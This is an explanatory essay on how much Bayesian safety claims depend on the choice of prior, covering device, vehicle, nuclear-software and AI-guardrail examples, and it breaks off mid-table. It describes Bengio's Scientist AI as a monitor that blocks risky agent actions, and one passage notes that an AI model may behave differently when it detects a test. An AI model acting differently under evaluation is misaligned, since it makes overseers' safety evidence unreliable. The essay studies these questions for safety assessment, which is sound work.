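# How much a Bayesian safety claim depends on its prior, and whether full-support priors remove the dependence

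## What a Bayesian safety claim is and where the prior enters

A Bayesian safety claim is a statement that, given some evidence, the probability of a specified harm is below a stated limit. An engineer may claim that an automated vehicle causes a fatal crash on fewer than one mile in a hundred million. A monitor attached to an AI system may estimate a chance of less than one in a million that the system's next action does serious damage. To reach such a figure, an assessor first assigns probabilities, called the prior, to the possible descriptions of the system, and then updates them on the evidence using Bayes' rule. When evidence is plentiful, assessors who start from different priors usually reach similar conclusions. But serious harms are rare, and the evidence often includes no cases of them, so the prior can determine the result.

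### A device that may be faulty

Suppose an assessor considers two hypotheses about a device. Either it is sound and never fails, or it is faulty and has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on each run. From experience with similar products, the assessor assigns a prior probability of 90 per cent to "sound" and 10 per cent to "faulty". The device then completes 100 runs without a failure.

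The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. It is 1 for the sound device and 0.99^100, or about 0.366, for the faulty one. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 100 clean runs | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
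|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (never fails) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.961 |
| Faulty (fails 1 time in 100) | 0.10 | 0.366 | 0.037 | 0.039 |

A safety claim concerns what will happen next, so it requires the posterior predictive probability, which is the probability of a future event averaged over the hypotheses by their posterior weights. For a failure on the next run, this is 0.961 × 0 + 0.039 × 0.01, or about one in 2,600. A second assessor who started with a 50 per cent prior on the fault would still give it 27 per cent after the same 100 runs, and would put the chance of failure on the next run at about one in 370. The two claims differ by a factor of seven even though they concern the same device and use the same record.

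### When evidence outweighs the prior

Bayes' rule is easiest to read in odds. Write F for "faulty", S for "sound" and D for the data:

P(F | D) / P(S | D) = (P(F) / P(S)) × (P(D | F) / P(D | S))

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, and the evidence affects them only through that ratio. The first assessor starts at odds of 1 to 9 on a fault, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 0.366 gives posterior odds of about 0.04.

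Each clean run multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.99. After 1,000 clean runs, the combined factor is about 0.00004, and the two assessors put the odds of a fault at roughly 1 to 200,000 and 1 to 23,000. At this point, statisticians say the data have swamped the prior. The ninefold gap between the assessors' odds remains, but it no longer matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the device is sound, though it would matter to someone who needs the failure probability to the nearest power of ten.

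The second assessor needs about 219 clean runs to reach the odds at which the first one began. If the suspected fault appeared in one run in a million instead of one in a hundred, the second assessor would need about 2.2 million, and a thousand clean runs would lower the first assessor's probability only from 10 per cent to 9.99. These numbers depend on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected amount, per observation, by which the log-likelihood under the true distribution exceeds that under another. If the device is sound, the divergence is about 0.01 against the one-in-a-hundred fault and about a millionth against the one-in-a-million fault. The smaller the divergence, the more runs it takes to move the posterior far from the prior. When two hypotheses give every recorded observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is exactly one and the odds never change.

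### Who makes Bayesian safety claims

Assessors of safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems, have made claims of this kind for decades, and automated vehicles are a newer case. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) treat the probability of a fatality per mile as unknown, place a prior over its possible values and update it on the miles driven. The resulting claim has the form "with probability 0.95, the rate is below this bound". A classical confidence statement sounds similar but means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record as clean as this one would have occurred at most 5 per cent of the time. Unlike the classical statement, the Bayesian claim gives a probability that the vehicle meets the bound, and it needs a prior to do so.

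Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that testing may provide little data on them. American human drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per hundred million miles in 2013. A company whose vehicles come near that rate will usually record none in testing, and if one did occur, the redesign that followed could make the earlier record obsolete. Assessors often choose a prior because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics convenient. Zhao and colleagues point out that this adds unjustified assumptions, and that with few or no failures the conclusion is "seriously sensitive" to them. Their method updates every prior that fits a limited set of stated beliefs and reports the least favourable result. Research on such conservative methods continues, for software in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) and for vehicles in *The Impact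 of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). One use the vehicle paper describes is a staged release, in which safe operation so far supports a stronger prediction about the next period.

A more ambitious kind of claim comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the scientific director of LawZero, an AI safety research organisation. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if honesty is built into an AI, safety follows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes his design, called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses the weighted theories to assign probabilities to answers to questions. The system is meant to have no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail around an AI agent,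 meaning a system that plans and acts by itself. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm from each action the agent proposes, and block the action if that probability passed a threshold or if harm were plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety rules.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a committee to explain why individual theories matter, and not only their average. The committee's members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging their estimates of harm works like a vote, so it can lead to approving a harmful action when the correct member is in the minority. Acting on the highest estimate avoids this, because the correct member's estimate cannot exceed it. In practice, the theories are not equally credible, so the paper weighs each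 one by its posterior and derives upper limits on the true probability of harm.

The device example shows the effect of this caution and a second way the prior affects the result. After 100 clean runs, the first assessor's average estimate of the probability of failure is 0.0004, while the worse of the two hypotheses gives 0.01. Which figure applies depends on whether "faulty" still counts as plausible. If plausible means a posterior above 5 per cent, the first assessor has dropped the hypothesis, at 3.9 per cent, and the second has kept it, at 27 per cent, so they would use different guardrails on the same evidence.

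### Three ways a prior can mislead

An assessor may consider the right hypotheses but give them the wrong prior probabilities. For example, an assessor might give a faulty device only a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. Each run of the device is evidence about whether it is faulty, and a single failure proves that it is, since a sound device never fails. Evidence corrects the wrong probabilities, and the number of observations this takes depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ.

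The prior may also leave out the true hypothesis. Suppose the device in fact fails one time in 10,000, a possibility to which neither assessor gave any weight. It has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a failure. If it does, the first assessor will put the probability of failure on the next run at about 5 in a hundred million, which is about 2,000 times too low, and the record will contain no sign of the error. The first failure rules out "sound" and leaves all the weight on "faulty", and from then on the estimate is a hundred times too high. More data cannot make it settle at the true value, because a hypothesis with prior probability zero has posterior probability zero whatever its likelihood. Statisticians call a model misspecified when, as here, no hypothesis under consideration describes the process that produces the data.

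A misspecified posterior may never converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior split evenly between two wrong hypotheses, that the coin is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. Suppose each bias is 90 per cent. The posterior odds are then 729 to 1 for the heads-biased coin whenever heads leads by three, and 729 to 1 for the tails-biased coin whenever tails leads by three. Tosses of a fair coin will keep producing both leads forever, so the assessor will keep switching between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and in the other.

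Finally, the data may not distinguish between two hypotheses. The same paper describes a system that learns about harm from a record of past cases. Under one theory, the label "harm" marks cases in which harm occurred; under the other, it marks cases in which harm was recorded. While the recording works, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the recording ever fails, the problem gets worse, because updating on the faulty record tends to shift weight from the theory about harm to the theory about records. Bengio's blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) describes a wider class of such cases. Several causal models can fit even infinitely many observations if nobody has tried all the interventions on which the models differ. An assessor who is about to permit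 an untried action faces this problem.

### Parametric, non-parametric and full-support priors

The usual remedy for a missing hypothesis is to consider more hypotheses, and statisticians classify priors by how many they cover. A parametric prior covers hypotheses that differ only in a fixed, finite list of numbers. Zhao and colleagues use a vehicle model with one such number, the probability of failure per mile, and assume that it is constant and that each mile is independent of the others. They acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold, for instance because the software changes during testing or road conditions vary. No prior over this one number can represent a vehicle that is safe in summer but dangerous on ice.

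A non-parametric prior covers a space of distributions too large to describe with a fixed, finite list of numbers. It could let the chance of failure vary with weather, traffic, software version and the history of the trip in ways the assessor has not specified in advance. The name is misleading, since such priors often involve infinitely many parameters.

A prior has full support on a stated space of hypotheses if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis in that space, where a neighbourhood is the set of hypotheses within some positive distance. The definition uses neighbourhoods because each single point in a continuous space usually has probability zero. If the hypotheses can be listed one by one, it is enough that each has positive probability. Full support on one space does not rule out excluding hypotheses outside it. For example, a uniform prior over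 failure rates between 0 and 1 has full support on the failure rates, but it excludes every vehicle whose failures are not independent from mile to mile. A non-parametric prior can cover a very large space and still give zero probability to some neighbourhoods in it. Consistency theorems describe what full support guarantees as data accumulate, and their conclusions depend on how one measures the distance between hypotheses.

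The Scientist AI proposal relies on a broad prior. Bengio hopes that hypotheses written as computer programs of any size or form will include a correct one, or at least the best one a human could conceive. If the prior gives every hypothesis some weight, and shorter ones more, then the correct hypothesis should remain plausible as evidence rules out others, and the guardrail will take into account any harm it predicts.

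The 2024 bounds hold only if the true theory has prior weight above zero. Bengio's summary for general readers, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, states this condition as "a sufficiently broad prior". In the newest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require a positive prior probability for every causal model in their class and assume that the class contains a correct one. They defend this assumption on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and computer code are general enough to express every known scientific model. They also grant that misspecification, insufficient data or a bad prior can make the posterior wrong, and they measure safety against that posterior rather than the unknown truth. In their account, whether the data suffice for the posterior to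 recognise the relevant hazards is a separate question that the theorems do not settle.

Data on common events would eventually expose a bad set of prior weights, so the problem might correct itself. But a guardrail against catastrophe needs a risk assessment before the first catastrophe happens. How much does a prior that rules nothing out protect that assessment against a wrong model, and how much does the assessment still depend on the weights somebody chose?

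## Estimating a rare harm from a record with few or no failures

The faulty device had only two possible failure rates. An assessor of a real system can rarely narrow the possibilities that far, so they treat the probability of failure on each trial, p, as an unknown number between 0 and 1. A trial may be a mile driven, a demand on a reactor's protection system or a prompt sent to a language model. Suppose a system has completed 1,000 trials without a failure. The assessor wants to know how likely the system is to fail on the next trial, and how likely it is to fail at least once in the next million.

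### From a prior to a prediction

The standard calculation assumes that p is the same on every trial and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another. The assessor then expresses the prior as a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The density of Beta(a, b) at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

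and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, which makes it the uniform prior. If a is below 1, the curve rises without limit as p approaches zero.

A system with failure probability p gets through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

which is another beta distribution, Beta(a, b + n). The posterior predictive probability of a failure on the next trial is the mean of that distribution:

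P(next trial fails) = a / (a + b + n)

When n is 1,000 and both a and b are small, the denominator is close to 1,000, so the estimate is close to a/1,000. Halving a halves the estimate, while raising b from 1 to 10 changes it by less than 1 per cent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret a beta prior as equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b trials. If the real record has no failures, these imaginary failures make up the whole numerator. With ten real failures, the numerator would be a + 10, and changing a from 1 to 1/2 would lower the estimate by about 5 per cent.

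The chance of surviving the next m trials follows from applying the formula one trial at a time, adding 1 to n after each success:

P(no failure in next m) = (b+n)/(a+b+n) × (b+n+1)/(a+b+n+1) × … × (b+n+m−1)/(a+b+n+m−1)

For large n this is close to (n/(n + m))^a, so a now appears as an exponent.

### One record under three priors

Under the uniform prior, after 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance of failure on the next trial is 1/1,002. The chance of no failures in the next million trials is (1,001/1,002) × (1,002/1,003) × … × (1,001,000/1,001,001), which simplifies to 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.001. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 0.999.

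The Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). After 1,000 trials without a failure, it gives a failure probability of 0.5/1,001, or 1 in 2,002, for the next trial. The chance of no failures in the next million trials is about the square root of 1,000/1,001,000, which is 0.032, so the chance of at least one failure is about 0.97.

A third assessor thinks the system may be incapable of failing. This assessor puts half the prior probability on p = 0 exactly and spreads the other half uniformly. A system that cannot fail completes 1,000 clean trials with certainty, while under the uniform half the average of (1 − p)^1000 is 1/1,001. The posterior probability that the system can fail is then

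(0.5/1,001) / (0.5 + 0.5/1,001) = 1/1,002

If it can fail, its chance of failing on the next trial is 1/1,002, as before. Multiplying this by the 1/1,002 chance that it can fail gives an overall chance of 1 in 1,004,004. The chance of at least one failure in the next million trials is 1/1,002 × 0.999, or about 0.001.

| Prior | Failure on the next trial | At least one failure in the next million | 95% upper limit on p |
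|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 1,002 | 0.999 | 0.0030 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1 in 2,002 | 0.97 | 0.0019 |
| Half on "cannot fail", half uniform | 1 in 1,004,004 | 0.001 | 0 |

The third assessor's figure of one in a million is an average over two possibilities. The system either never fails or, with a probability of 0.1 per cent, can fail and will do so about a thousand times in the next million trials. The third assessor therefore gives only a 0.1 per cent chance of at least one failure in those trials, while a system known to fail at a rate of one in a million would have a 63 per cent chance. In both cases the expected number of failures is about one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the failures of a deployed language model by multiplying the expected number of queries by the estimated failure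 probability. That product is a sound average under any of the three priors, but if a single failure would be catastrophic, an assessor needs the probability of at least one failure.

A single failure would bring the assessors much closer together because, as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) points out, it eliminates "cannot fail". If the thousandth trial had failed, the third assessor would have only the uniform half of the prior left and would agree with the first on 2/1,002. That one trial would have raised the third assessor's estimate about 2,000-fold.

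### The rule of three

The classical, or frequentist, confidence limit needs no prior. At the 95 per cent level it is the value of p that satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate after 1,000 trials with no failures. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, reports that regulators call for the rule when a clinical trial records no case of a side effect. It warns that the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the true one.

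Supporting a claim that the probability of failure is at most one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure at 95 per cent confidence, and about 4.6 million at 99 per cent. Zhao and colleagues report a calculation by the research organisation RAND that an automated vehicle would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The same formula gives that figure.

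A uniform prior gives nearly the same 95 per cent upper limit as the rule of three, 3/n, because the posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds p after n clean trials is (1 − p)^(n+1). The Jeffreys prior gives a limit of about 1.92/n. Supporting a claim at 95 per cent that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean trials with the uniform prior and 1.9 million with the Jeffreys prior. A third assessor gives "cannot fail" a prior probability of one half and spreads the rest uniformly over the possible failure rates. This assessor needs only 18 clean trials to support the same claim, because the posterior probability of "cannot fail" is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 95 per cent at n = 18.

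The rule of three gives an upper limit for the failure probability, but people sometimes misapply it to the number of failures in a future run. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise the inference that three is a reasonable upper limit for failures in the next n trials when the first n had none. Under a uniform prior, the chance of more than k failures in those next n trials is about 1 in 2^(k+1). The chance of more than three is therefore about 1/16, which is above 5 per cent, and the chance of more than four is about 1/32, so they suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts.

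Using an upper limit is also not always cautious, because overstating one risk can understate another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.00023 for the false-positive rate, and using that limit in Bayes' rule gives a 1.8 per cent chance that the baby has the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead based a prior on what they and medical experts knew about the test. The resulting posterior mean for the false-positive rate was lower, which raised the chance of disease to 5.3 per cent.

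Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong the evidence is when evaluators try to provoke harmful output from an AI model and see none. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other. If the higher rate is 1 per cent, 458 harmless responses shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If the higher rate is one in a million, the same shift requires about 4.6 million harmless responses. If testing is limited to 100,000 prompts, seeing no harmful responses cannot halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

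A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptable one. One failed attack therefore divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without harm to do the same if the dangerous model caused harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable model on 1 in 2,000. The attack success rates are hypothetical, and an assessor would need evidence for both before using such figures. An attack that succeeds equally often against both models provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

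### Which prior expresses ignorance?

Supporters of the uniform prior appeal to the principle of indifference, under which an assessor with no reason to favour one value of p over another should treat them all alike. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the resulting estimate, (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), and describes it as common in safety work. It calls the prior generally conservative because its mean is 1/2. Tuyl and colleagues also favour the uniform prior, one of only two common "non-informative" priors they found to agree with the rule of three.

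A uniform prior on p does not give each order of magnitude equal weight. It puts 90 per cent of its probability on failure rates above one in ten, and only one part in a million on rates below one in a million. An assessor who has no idea whether p is nearer one in a thousand or one in a million might prefer a prior that is uniform over log p, which gives each factor of ten the same probability.

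This prior has a density proportional to 1/p and needs a floor, because there are infinitely many factors of ten between any positive number and zero. With a floor f far below 1/n, the posterior mean is approximately

[1/(n + 1)] / [ln(1/f) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)]

For 1,000 trials without a failure and a floor of one in a billion, the denominator is 20.72 − 7.49, and the estimated chance of failure on the next trial is about 1 in 13,000. The chance of at least one failure in the next million trials is 0.52. If the assessor lowers the floor to 10^−15, the estimate for the next trial falls to 1 in 27,000 and the chance of a failure in the next million falls to 0.26. The assessor can't use the record to choose the floor, because a system with a failure rate at either floor would almost certainly have passed all 1,000 trials.

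Jeffreys wanted a rule whose result would not depend on whether someone wrote the problem in terms of p or log p. *Theory of Probability revisited* (2008) credits his book with the general principle, which uses Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in the parameter. For one trial this is 1/(p(1 − p)). Taking the square root as the prior density gives

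p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2)

or Beta(1/2, 1/2). If an assessor rewrites the problem in terms of log p and applies the rule again, the same beliefs come out. That consistency is a real advantage over the principle of indifference, but it does not make the prior a description of what anyone knows about a particular system. The Jeffreys prior gives about 640 times as much probability as the uniform prior to failure rates below one in a million, and no evidence about the system enters its derivation.

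Winkler and colleagues object that both priors give a 50 per cent chance that p is above 0.5, which nobody would believe of most products under test. They recommend basing the prior on actual knowledge. In one example, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused 15 per 10,000. They take the old rate as the prior mean, assume a 95 per cent chance that the new rate is less than five times the old one, and fit a beta distribution with a = 0.042. The posterior mean is 0.022 per cent, far below the rule-of-three limit of 1.8 per cent.

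Yet this informative prior has the same weakness as the default ones. At the old agent's rate, 167 patients would all avoid a reaction 78 per cent of the time, so the record is weak evidence of an improvement. But the estimate fell sevenfold, from 0.15 to 0.022 per cent, mainly because the curve fitting produced a tiny a. If the assessor instead put 95 per cent of the prior on a rate of 0.118 per cent and 5 per cent on 0.75 per cent, the prior would satisfy the same two judgments, but the posterior mean would be 0.13 per cent, six times higher. Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method of Zhao and colleagues, avoids having to choose between such priors.

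### When "cannot fail" can have a probability of its own

No beta prior gives any probability to p = 0 exactly, so an assessor who thinks a system might never fail must add that probability separately. It would be odd to expect this of hardware, since parts wear out. But software fails when an input triggers a design fault, so it never fails if it never receives such an input. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. They restrict the idea to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect".

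The attraction is that a probability of perfection does not wear away with use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) splits the failure probability into the chance that the software is faulty and the chance that it fails if faulty. The probability of surviving n demands is then

P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − P(fails if faulty))^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays constant. Only the part of the prior that produces the first term could therefore support a high probability of surviving an unlimited number of demands.

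Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, one of them so simple and so thoroughly analysed that a claim of perfection is plausible. A formal proof that the program meets its specification can support that claim, and good development practice can support it less strongly. Povyakalo and Strigini observe that developers often support a claim of low failure probability only with evidence about the development process, and that current knowledge of software engineering does not justify doing so.

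Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar verification and using the fraction that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use as a starting point for the prior. They caution that even an extensive history cannot distinguish systems with no faults from those whose faults appear extremely rarely, so they attach the prior confidence to a range of very low failure rates. For vehicles, they set a floor of about 10^−15 per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is.

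In the 1,000-trial example, suppose the third assessor moves the half of the prior at p = 0 (no faults) to p = one in a million (very rare faults). The chance of a failure in the next million trials then rises from 0.001 to 0.63. The thousand clean trials are almost no evidence for one value over the other, since a system with p = one in a million passes them all with probability 0.999.

The result also depends on how the other half of the prior is spread over possible failure rates. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, informally define testability as the probability that a program fails under test if it contains at least one fault. A uniform spread makes faulty systems very testable, because most of them would fail within a few trials. Suppose another assessor gives "cannot fail" the same 50 per cent prior probability as the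 third assessor did, but assumes that a faulty system fails on average once in 10,000 trials. After 1,000 clean trials, this assessor's probability of a fault has fallen only from 50 per cent to 47.5, and the chance of a failure in the next million trials is also about 47.5 per cent.

Engineers mostly lack the usual grounds for claiming that a system dependent on machine learning is perfect. Zhao and colleagues noted in their road-testing study that engineers could not yet prove the design of machine-learning components correct, although they might still be able to do so for a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings a car to a stop. A language model that chooses its words by random sampling is a poor candidate for a claim of perfection. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how rarely a well-trained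 model might produce an unsafe output. At that rate, the paper's example sampling budget of ten responses per prompt would almost never reveal one.

### Test driving and residual risk

The choice of prior directly affects the cost of testing vehicles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to shorten the test driving that manufacturers use to show that the risk left after all safety measures is acceptable. Its main example is an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The paper follows ISO 21448, an international standard for vehicle functions that can be unsafe even when no component malfunctions.

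The model counts events over distance. If unwanted braking occurs independently at an average rate A per kilometre, the chance of none in d kilometres is e^(−Ad). Setting this equal to the accepted error probability α gives the required distance:

d = −ln(α)/A

At α = 0.05 this is the rule of three again, with kilometres in place of trials. Raising the confidence level from the 67 per cent in the standard's example to 99 per cent multiplies the required distance by about 4.2. The paper gives 4.6, which would be correct for a starting level of 63 per cent.

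A flat prior over the rate gives the same distance, because the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds A is also e^(−Ad). Betschinske and colleagues trace the standard's formula to a Bayesian derivation. Other researchers have used the Jeffreys prior, whose density for a rate R is proportional to R^(−1/2), and obtained shorter distances. The required distance falls by 36 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, from 3.00/A to 1.92/A, and by 57 per cent at 67 per cent confidence.

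Betschinske and colleagues object that the Jeffreys prior puts more relative weight near zero than a flat prior does, contrary to the principle of indifference. They conclude that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less test driving. The calculation supports them, because the vehicle and its record are the same in both cases and the reduction in test driving comes entirely from the shape of the prior.

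Their recommendation to use a flat prior by default is harder to defend by appealing to indifference, because an engineer could equally describe the vehicle by the average distance between events, 1/R. A flat prior over that distance implies a density proportional to 1/R² for the rate R, and with no events on record the posterior has an infinite total and gives no answer. The better argument for a flat prior over the rate is that its results match the frequentist test, which limits how often a vehicle that is worse than acceptable will pass.

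They accept that real information, such as experience with earlier vehicle programmes, could shorten the testing. But they found no standard method for turning such experience into a prior, and they warn that a small change to the software can shift its behaviour enough to make the old record unrepresentative.

### Dependent trials and changed conditions

All these figures treat the trials as independent. Suppose the 1,000 trials came in 100 batches of ten, and all ten trials in a batch succeed or fail together. Then there are only 100 independent observations, and the uniform prior gives a probability of failure of 1 in 102 for the next batch, instead of 1 in 1,002 for the next trial.

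Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons to expect some dependence between outcomes. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a vehicle to make several mistakes in a row, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* reports that small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative results.

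If test outcomes may be dependent, further tests without failure can lower confidence in a system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes independence with one who allows for doubt about it and takes the least favourable prior. As failure-free tests accumulate, the first assessor's confidence that the system meets its target approaches certainty, while the second's rises to a peak and then declines towards zero.

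In an extreme case, a long record without failures can favour a bad system over a good one. Suppose the good system fails independently once in a million trials on average. Its probability of completing ten million trials without a failure is only e^(−10), or about 0.00005. The bad system has a 1 per cent failure probability, but all its trials in a given period succeed or fail together, so it completes any number of them without a failure with probability 0.99. After ten million clean trials, the likelihood ratio favours the bad system by about 22,000 to 1. An assessor who gave the bad system any appreciable prior probability would have to conclude that the system is probably the bad one. An assessor who assumes independence gives the bad system a prior probability of zero, so no record could lead them to that conclusion.

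The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Suppose that 1 per cent of use involves a situation that never arose in testing, and that the assessor has a separate uniform prior, with a mean of 0.5, on the failure probability there. This situation alone adds 0.005 to the overall probability of failure, five times the estimate from the 1,000 clean trials, and further testing under the old conditions would not reduce it. Moving a vehicle to another country or retraining one of its components raises the same problem. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Kaur notes, so even test prompts drawn from real use can give an unrepresentative record.

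## Bounding the answer over every prior that fits what is known

An assessor who cannot justify a single prior can use a set of them. Robust Bayesian analysis applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and reports the range of answers. If the range is narrow, the choice among those priors matters little, but if it is wide, the assessor needs further assumptions to draw a conclusion from the record. The range depends on how the assessor chooses the set. One method starts from a chosen prior and allows for a small error in it. Another starts from one or two beliefs and includes every prior consistent with them.

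### A chosen prior with a small share of any other

In an epsilon-contamination set, every prior has the form

(1 − ε) × chosen prior + ε × any other prior

With ε = 0.01, the assessor trusts the chosen prior for 99 per cent of the probability and assumes nothing about the remaining 1 per cent.

With a uniform prior and the previous section's record of 1,000 clean trials, the chance of failure on the next trial is 1 in 1,002. Allowing 1 per cent contamination widens this to a range from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 590. The low end occurs when the free 1 per cent is assigned to "cannot fail". A clean record is 1,001 times as probable for a system that cannot fail as it is under the uniform prior, so the 1 per cent grows to 91 per cent of the posterior. The high end occurs when the free 1 per cent is assigned to a failure rate of about 0.0027. A system with that rate has a 7 per cent chance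 of passing all 1,000 trials, compared with about 0.1 per cent under the uniform prior, so the 1 per cent grows to 41 per cent of the posterior.

The assessor who put half the prior on "cannot fail" and spread the rest uniformly estimated about 1 in 1,000,000. The same contamination can raise that to about 1 in 120,000. As ε shrinks to zero, the range narrows to the answer from the chosen prior, but the example shows that a small doubt about a prior can leave the probability of a rare event very uncertain.

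### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers often have no complete prior. They may be able to defend only one statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference updates all of them and takes the answer least favourable to the system.

The idea grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its designers originally wanted the main protection system's software to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall an informal argument from that time that people who were reasonably confident of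 1 in 10,000 could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat the weaker figure as certain. The paper examines when such an argument is valid.

Before any testing, it rarely is. Suppose the assessor believes with probability t that p, the probability of failure on each trial, is at most e. The least favourable prior puts the t as high as the belief allows, at p = e, and the remaining 1 − t at p = 1, a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next trial is then

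t × e + (1 − t)

With t = 0.9 and e = 0.0001, this is just over 10 per cent. To claim 1 in 1,000 on this basis, an assessor would need 99.91 per cent confidence in 1 in 10,000. All of the assessor's remaining doubt counts as probability of failure, because nothing rules out a system that always fails.

### Deriving the least favourable prior

A clean record rules out p = 1 at once, so the doubtful share has to sit somewhere else. After n clean trials, the posterior mean of p is

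E[p(1 − p)^n] / E[(1 − p)^n]

where E stands for an average over the prior. To find the highest value this can take, ask whether any prior that fits the belief gives a mean above some number v. Multiplying out, this happens exactly when

E[(p − v)(1 − p)^n] > 0

The left side is the prior average of a single function of p. This average is largest when all the probability is at the point where the function is highest. The belief requires a share t of the probability to stay at or below e and the remaining 1 − t to stay above it, but the probability can move freely within each region. The least favourable prior therefore needs only one point in each region, which is why worst-case priors consist of a few spikes even when the assessor's real opinion is smooth.

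The function rises from p = 0 up to

z = (1 + nv) / (n + 1)

and falls afterwards. Since z lies above e, the highest point of the lower region is e itself, and the highest point of the upper region is z. The worst posterior mean is the value of v that satisfies

v = [t e (1 − e)^n + (1 − t) z (1 − z)^n] / [t (1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − z)^n]

Bishop and colleagues proved the same two-point result. The upper point, about 1/n above the worst mean, balances two effects. A higher failure rate would worsen the estimate more, but the clean record would also leave that rate with less weight.

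For t = 0.9, e = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the upper point is 0.00114. A system with that failure rate completes 1,000 clean trials with probability 0.32, compared with 0.90 for a system at 0.0001. The upper point's share therefore falls from 10 per cent to 3.8 per cent, and the posterior mean is

0.962 × 0.0001 + 0.038 × 0.00114 ≈ 0.00014

or about 1 in 7,200. One thousand clean trials have reduced the worst case about 700-fold. The table compares this with the answers from single priors on the same record.

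| Prior | Prior probability that p is at most 0.0001 | Failure on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
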